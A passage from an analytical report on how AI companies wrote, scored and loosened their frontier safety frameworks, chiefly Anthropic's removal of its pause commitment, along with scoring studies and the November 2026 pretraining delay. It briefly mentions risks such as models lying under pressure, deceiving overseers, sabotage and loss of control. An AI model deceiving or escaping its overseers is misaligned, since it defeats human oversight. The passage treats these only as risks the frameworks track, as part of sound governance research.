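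xAI has the plainest numbers. In the August 2025 version of its framework, it accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, it requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the test can check these thresholds, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass the second. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised xAI for not specifying what happens after a breach. It found the opposite problem at Meta, the only company with thresholds based on outcomes: Meta had described the harms it wanted to prevent in some detail but set the trigger for action too high.

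### The 65-criterion study

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured the strength of these passages by scoring the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Most of the researchers were at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management. The criteria come from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues that adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos also co-wrote the new study, so the researchers were in part applying their own standard.

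The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification asks whether a company looks for known and unknown dangers and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation asks how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that a model had exceeded it.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
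- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what auditors, the board and the public can see.

Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, a company should state the most harm it would accept in each domain, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. Scores run in fixed steps from 0% for a subject the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency. The team published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

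| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
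| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies the best passage in any framework for each criterion. Its total is the weighted sum of the highest score that any of the twelve companies received on each criterion. This total is three times the median and twenty points above that of Anthropic, the highest-scoring real company.

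Some of the best passages came from companies that don't lead the field. Naver scored 90% for saying how often it would evaluate models (every three months, or whenever performance rises sixfold). Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages on security that name specific encryption standards. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with weaker models find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to act on them.

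Almost all the frameworks are weak on some subjects. No company scored above 10% for searching for unidentified risks. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and the frameworks mostly describe research on this that companies hope to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

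The ranking is less solid than the general picture. It depends on giving governance the same weight as the other three dimensions. Averaging only those three puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic (33% to 29%) and Google DeepMind ahead of G42 (23% to 20%). The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and a company whose assessor helps draft its framework will probably score higher. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company with strict practices but a short document scores badly, and one that sets its threshold uselessly high can score well. Companies have also revised some of the frameworks since. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions.

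### Does it make sense to borrow from aviation and nuclear power?

One objection to the study is that its criteria come from industries that don't much resemble AI. Aviation engineers have decades of accident records and can estimate how often a part will fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that help people start pandemics, so a company that states no probability may only be admitting that it doesn't know. A low score would then reflect how new the science is more than any lack of care.

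Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They call their criteria aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also think the explanation differs between dimensions. Boards, auditors and risk officers do similar work in any industry, so AI companies could adopt good governance now but mostly haven't. For risk analysis, the methods may not exist yet.

The objection is most persuasive against the criteria on analysis and evaluation, where companies lose marks for not stating tolerances as probabilities. But removing that dimension and averaging the other three raises the median only from 18% to about 19%, so the low scores must have other causes as well. Some of the criteria also match promises the companies made themselves, such as setting thresholds and assigning responsibilities.

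The 54% figure is good evidence that stronger frameworks are possible, because AI companies have already written every passage that counts towards it. It is weaker evidence that the criteria measure safety. An AI company could copy a bank's internal audit system and still have auditors who cannot tell whether a test for dangerous capabilities works. The study is a better measure of how much the companies have committed to than of how safe their models are.

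### Necessary detail and narrower promises

Companies had to add detail to the Seoul text, since nobody can test a model for "severe risks" without deciding which ones to look for. Amazon's reference to a non-expert, Microsoft's four risk levels and Naver's three-month evaluation interval all turn a general promise into one that an outsider could at least try to check. But a company narrows the promise when its wording leaves out risks, situations or duties that the pledge covered.

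Companies use different baselines to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone trying to cause harm. A baseline is necessary because a model that repeats information found in any library adds little danger. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Amazon compares with "publicly available research or tools". Meta's critical threshold, at which it promises to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.

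If a company released a free model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and a competitor found the same ability in its own new model six months later, the companies' frameworks could lead to different conclusions about the new model. Under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's comparison, it would still be dangerous because the baseline would not have changed. Under Meta's wording, it would fall short of the critical threshold because it would no longer be unique, and Amazon could count the earlier model as an existing tool. In this case, the choice of baseline determines whether one company's careless release lowers the standard for the rest.

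Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the dependence on competitors explicit. It said that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The Frontier Model Forum has defended relative standards, arguing that fixed ones could put careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a legitimate concern, but a fixed threshold with a stated exception would let outsiders see when a company had used the exception, while a relative standard can loosen without any announcement.

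Companies also left themselves more discretion over halting than the Seoul promise allowed. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50% on its commitment to stop, and scored eight of the twelve at 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft only as far as is "commercially practicable", so the strength of the protection depends on its cost.

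The signatories promised to seek outside advice on their thresholds and to explain their choices, but this part of the threshold clause is almost absent from their frameworks. Nearly every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, and Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and industry forums. Companies may have consulted officials privately, but that would not meet the promise to explain. They did better at giving examples of intolerable situations, which the clause also requires. Meta published threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and xAI listed five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon.

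Cohere openly excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI from its framework because it considered the research on them too immature. It included illegal discrimination, whereas the Seoul pledge mentions societal risks only in general terms, as a subject for research. These choices may suit a company that sells to businesses and doesn't build the most capable models, but they make the framework a different promise from the one Cohere signed.

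A few companies went further than the pledge, which does not require outside checks. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. It also promised to protect employees who report violations. G42's promise is stronger on paper, but its models are less advanced than Anthropic's, so an audit is less likely to block a release.

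## How companies rewrite their frameworks

All twelve published frameworks describe a process for revising them, and some companies update theirs often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as long as they published the changes and the reasons. They do not need anyone else's agreement, so a company can keep its Seoul promise to have a framework while removing the framework's strictest rules.

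### Who may change a framework

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The Trust cannot veto changes. These rules have barely changed since the first version. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

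In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to record any change in the document before the change took effect. The company now has to publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so the public may not learn of a change until the day it applies.

Anthropic must also log the differences between versions, but the log has the least detail on the biggest change. It explains eleven changes one by one for version 2.0, and has only two sentences and a link to a blog post for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. The company's page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026), has marked-up comparisons with the previous text for four of the smaller revisions and none for version 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be unreadable, but readers had to find out for themselves what Anthropic had removed.

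### Anthropic's rules up to 2025

Anthropic built the 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Each level had its own list of protections. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could protect them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

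Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

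If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked whether the test was too cautious. If it was, they would write a better one and amend the policy before continuing; otherwise, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down its weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

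Anthropic's 2023 policy left very little room for loosening its rules because of competition. The company could imagine doing so in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible. A footnote added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

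Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but relaxed many of the details. The longest allowed gap between tests rose from three months to six. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science too immature to support a precise number. Signs of self-replication now led only to more tests, instead of automatically triggering stricter protections. Additions included a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

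Anthropic also brought back an excuse it had ruled out in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, traces how the emergency clause widened to cover any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause, which was still in version 2.2, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in such a case, and Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act.

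Anthropic had just broken some of the rules it relaxed. When it released version 2.0, it disclosed four lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, swapped some specified test tasks for others, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. It changed or clarified the text for three of the four. A three-day delay is trivial, and the company's explanation that frequent deadlines led teams to rush their testing is believable. But a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by changing the rule, and outsiders have to judge each time whether the old rule was a bad one.

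The 2025 edits were shorter, and Anthropic described both as minor. In version 2.1 it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic had used that promise in its 2023 policy to deal with not knowing what later levels should contain.

In version 2.2, Anthropic stopped requiring its Level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that attackers are more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing it. This may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in May 2025, the same month it first put Level 3 protections into use.

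### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. The announcement (Anthropic, 2026) explains at length why the old policy had fallen short but does not contain the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more direct in his own post, calling the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause the new version's biggest change.

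| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | Whenever protections lag behind capabilities | Whenever it lacks safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Only for its most capable models, and only if rivals are far behind or all have strong safeguards |
| Effect of careless rivals | None, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards it recommends |
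| Later, more capable models | Define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Review all thresholds when upgrading safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus non-binding goals |
| Regular duty | Tests every three months, or sooner if compute rises fourfold | Tests every six months, or sooner if compute rises fourfold | A public risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic now separates the commitments it will keep regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its existing ones. Security that could withstand state-backed hackers appears only in the recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Williams and Freund also found that the policy had dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references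 to cyber operations without explaining why.

An appendix sets out the remaining duties to delay, which apply only once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with a doubling in the rate of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research.

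| Rivals' position | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival that has one, or soon will, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
| At least one close rival has weak safeguards | Nothing that requires a delay |

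Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any rival's safeguard that works better and costs no more, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed. The signatories promised to halt work on a model whose risks they could not contain, and they attached no condition about competitors. Anthropic could answer that each company decides which risks are intolerable, and that a risk is tolerable if other developers' models would pose it anyway, but that reading would remove most of what the signatories promised.

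In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable and grades itself on. It must also publish Risk Reports, which cover the models it uses internally as well as those it sells and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, which gives the Trust more power over this decision than over the policy itself.

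The value of the Roadmap depends on how hard its goals are. By 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic had met two of them, launching research projects on security and writing an internal report. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Launching a project is easy, so the later goals will be a better test.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose when it had cut material from a public report, but narrowed the group entitled to read the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

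Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice. Under the July definition, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The duties to delay depend on this threshold, so any ambiguity in its definition makes them ambiguous too.

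How a framework defines its thresholds can determine what a company has to do. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the existing threshold for automating junior research work, but that this was getting harder to rule out. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. In the meantime, Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of what that case would have covered.

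### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in beta in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it was rated high or below.

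The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas the framework tracks and added AI self-improvement.

The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

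OpenAI's clause is tighter than the one in Anthropic's version 2.2, which did not commit the company to keeping better safeguards than the careless rival. But OpenAI judges whether each condition applies, and it could meet the last one with safeguards only slightly better than a rival's very poor ones.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, published in May 2024, set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The second, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each threshold and added the risk that a model might deceive the people overseeing it. The third, in September 2025, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that can automate AI research.

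Covering more subjects does not make the promise firmer, however. Google DeepMind also wrote that one developer's security measures would be worth much less to society unless other developers adopted them too. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this statement has no trigger or conditions, but it gives the company the same reason to hold back.

### The argument for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops to improve its protections while the rest carry on, that developer would fall behind and lose its influence over the field, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

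This justifies removing the pause only if rivals are close enough to take advantage of one and unwilling to slow down themselves, and if the company that stops had been making the others safer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that paused for a year would lose its place, though one that paused for a few weeks might not. Rivals do sometimes slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its own training in 2026. Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 of its framework that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

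Anthropic influences other developers, but the effect is hard to measure. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread partly through recruitment, because rivals copy the practices that attract candidates to Anthropic. He also accepts that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi gives that acceleration more weight in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic draws other companies into racing to build superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the best of those practices are still "woefully inadequate".

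The argument is therefore strong against an open-ended pause but weaker against a short one. Anthropic could have promised a fixed-length delay regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would have placed little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

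Anthropic's other main argument is that the early rules were guesses. It acknowledged this in its 2023 policy, comparing the task to "building the airplane while flying it". Biology became the clearest example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that they are safe, but the tests are too weak to show that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold does little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

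A company that is unsure about its risk measurements has good reason to change its tests and thresholds, but not its response to unacceptable risk, because it can still stop when in doubt. Anthropic similarly adopted its Level 3 protections as a precaution.

Anthropic also pointed out that RAND, a research organisation, considers SL5, the highest of its security levels, impossible at present. But Anthropic moved SL4, one level lower, into its industry recommendations, and RAND's view of SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is out of reach.

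Williams and Freund also report the argument that when crossing a threshold means costly protections or a pause, the company has a reason not to admit it has crossed. This is plausible, and the February episode shows how much can depend on a subjective judgement. But any rule with consequences creates this incentive, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the measuring. Anthropic instead removed the consequence and kept doing most of the measuring itself. Its policy requires an outside review only if a highly capable model is involved and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

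### The argument against

Critics say a promise that yields to competition will fail when people most need it. The pressure to release an unsafe model is greatest when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, but version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to delay in that situation. The duties apply when Anthropic is comfortably ahead or its rivals are already careful, and in both cases a delay would put it at less of a disadvantage.

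The clauses also interact badly. If three companies have comparable models and each will strengthen its safeguards only on strong evidence that the other two have done so, none will move first, even though all three might prefer that everyone had stronger safeguards. If one of the three has no interest in safety, its behaviour releases Anthropic from the duty to match its rivals and lets OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above the careless company's. Anthropic feared that the least careful developer would set the pace if others paused, but under these clauses that developer can lower everyone else's standards even if nobody pauses.

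Williams and Freund add that governments would notice if a leading company stopped work because it considered the risk unacceptable, whereas a Risk Report that reached the same conclusion but justified going ahead would attract much less attention. They also worry that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

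They nevertheless came to accept the rewrite after first reacting negatively, because version 2.2 already had an escape clause, they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that nobody follows. The escape clause does make the change smaller than it looked. Under the old policy, though, Anthropic started from strong protections and would have had to justify lowering them, whereas now it starts from weaker protections, and whether it has to raise them depends on what its rivals do.

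Honesty is a good reason to drop a promise that the company does not intend to keep, but it does not show that the company was unable to keep it. Events later in 2026 suggest that the company could have kept at least part of the promise.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several steps to slow Anthropic down. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He still rejected a halt to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

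Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it found its protections inadequate in January.

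Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff can use the model for safety and security work, but not for research aimed at making later models more capable. This gives researchers time to examine the model first. Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also held back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved.

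*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its protections are good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Other products had meanwhile appeared on schedule, including new Claude models ten days before the listing.

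Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, which is why Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus gave investors better evidence of the delay than readers of the safety framework had, because the framework did not mention it.

It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. According to the blog, he had also said in October that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. If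 so, the company could accept a longer delay than the one it announced in November, at least while it was ahead.

### Whether a framework required any of this

Version 3.4 did not require the training delay. Its duties to delay begin only with a highly capable model, and Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's recent decision to demand a higher standard before training its next generation of models. The policy states only that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a provision added in April.

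Anthropic may be close to the threshold. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data at Anthropic's invitation, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling, but in the rate of progress in overall capabilities, compared with the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. METR's estimate therefore does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though it suggests that the exact wording of the definition will soon matter a great deal.

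The 2023 policy might have required the same delay. It barred Anthropic from training past a tripped test until the security for the next level was ready, which is close to what Anthropic did voluntarily in November. No one can say whether a test would have tripped, because Anthropic left the levels above Level 3 largely undefined.

The waiting period was new. None of the three companies' frameworks described above has a fixed interval between training a model and using it to develop the next one. Google DeepMind's review of large-scale internal use is the closest, but it depends on a threshold and has no minimum length.

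The decision to hold back some releases is harder to classify because it depends on what the filters were meant to stop. If they were meant to stop chemical or biological misuse, releasing the models without them would have broken Anthropic's policy, which promised to keep such filters at least as robust as its earlier ones. But the policy no longer covered cyberattacks, if those were what the filters were for.

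Amodei does not think steps like these are enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that a single non-compliant company could endanger the public, so the rules should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. He wants a law that lets regulators block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. For much more capable models, it would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying.

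According to Diario TI, Anthropic's measures are experiments, and Amodei says only that he hopes to formalise them over time. A simple first step would be to describe the 14-day wait in a Risk Report. Version 3.4 of the existing policy would then require Anthropic to either follow that description or report that it has changed course.

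## How far companies did what they had promised

When Anthropic or OpenAI rewrites its framework, readers can compare the old text with the new one. It is harder to check whether a company follows its framework, because most of what it does is out of public view. Researchers have still scored many companies at once, and a few promises have been tested publicly.

### Scores for the White House promises

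Wang and colleagues split the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on each. A company earned a point only if its own published material, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described. For the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for instance, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had resources or authority.

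Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. They called this agreement substantial, but two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. When careful readers can't agree on whether a company kept a promise, the company can more easily claim that it did.

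The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%.

| Company | Score | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | September 2023 | No |
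| Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 | No |
| Palantir | 47% | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | No |
| Scale AI | 40% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No |

The six members of the Forum averaged 74.4%, and all scored at least 66%. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%, and none scored above 60%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the promises.

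These two splits are nearly the same, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored below the September average, so signing early does not seem to explain much by itself. Forum membership may not explain much either, if the Forum attracted companies that already published a lot about safety.

The averages for each promise varied more than the averages for the two groups of signatories.

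| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and scored full marks anyway. The other half averaged 84% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do, but only five reported safety tests |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered trust and safety teams |
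| Share information | 53% | All sixteen had joined a government-run consortium, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger on the White House's list |
| Help with society's large problems | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
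| Protect model weights | 23% | No company except Palantir scored above 67% |

The promise to protect model weights had the least evidence behind it by either of the averages Wang and colleagues give, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because their table of individual scores gives Palantir all three points for this promise, while their text lists it among eleven companies with none. Removing those points lowers 22.9% to 16.7%. The overall averages also include Palantir's points, but removing them would lower the average for companies outside the Forum by only one percentage point.

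Companies may have kept promises without saying so publicly, because only one of the eight required them to publish anything. Some promises were also a poor fit for several signatories, which do little model development and have few weights to protect.

Published statements can also make companies appear to have kept their promises more fully than they did. Wang and colleagues gave points for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter when a company's claim did not match the promise. Meta said it had shared information by publicly releasing material about its models, but it got no credit for this because the promise concerned sharing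 beyond public disclosure.

Journalists had reached a similar view earlier in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. But several people told the publication that the promises were a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than legislators could pass a law.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses more broadly whether companies' safety practices are adequate, regardless of what they have promised. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The reviewers chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

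| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
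| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

Existential safety covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Every company did worse on this than on information sharing, which suggests companies have found it easier to disclose what they do than to prepare for the most serious risks.

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in both studies, which rank Google third and Meta fourth but differ on whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first. The studies disagree much more about how good the leaders are. OpenAI kept 83% of its White House promises by Wang and colleagues' count but got a C from the institute's reviewers, who judged whether its practices were good enough. The reviewers also considered harm, criticising Meta over children's safety and mentioning a $375 million jury finding, whereas Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point for the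 partnerships.

Both teams relied heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so their agreement on ranking is weaker evidence than it appears. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not assess the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it.

The institute's reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect abandoned its earlier commitments to pause and that Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had retreated from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Because companies loosen their promises, researchers measuring the implementation gap need to compare conduct with both the original and current text.

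### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a team that would work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", one of the few safety promises from that period to include a number, and set a goal of solving the problem in four years.

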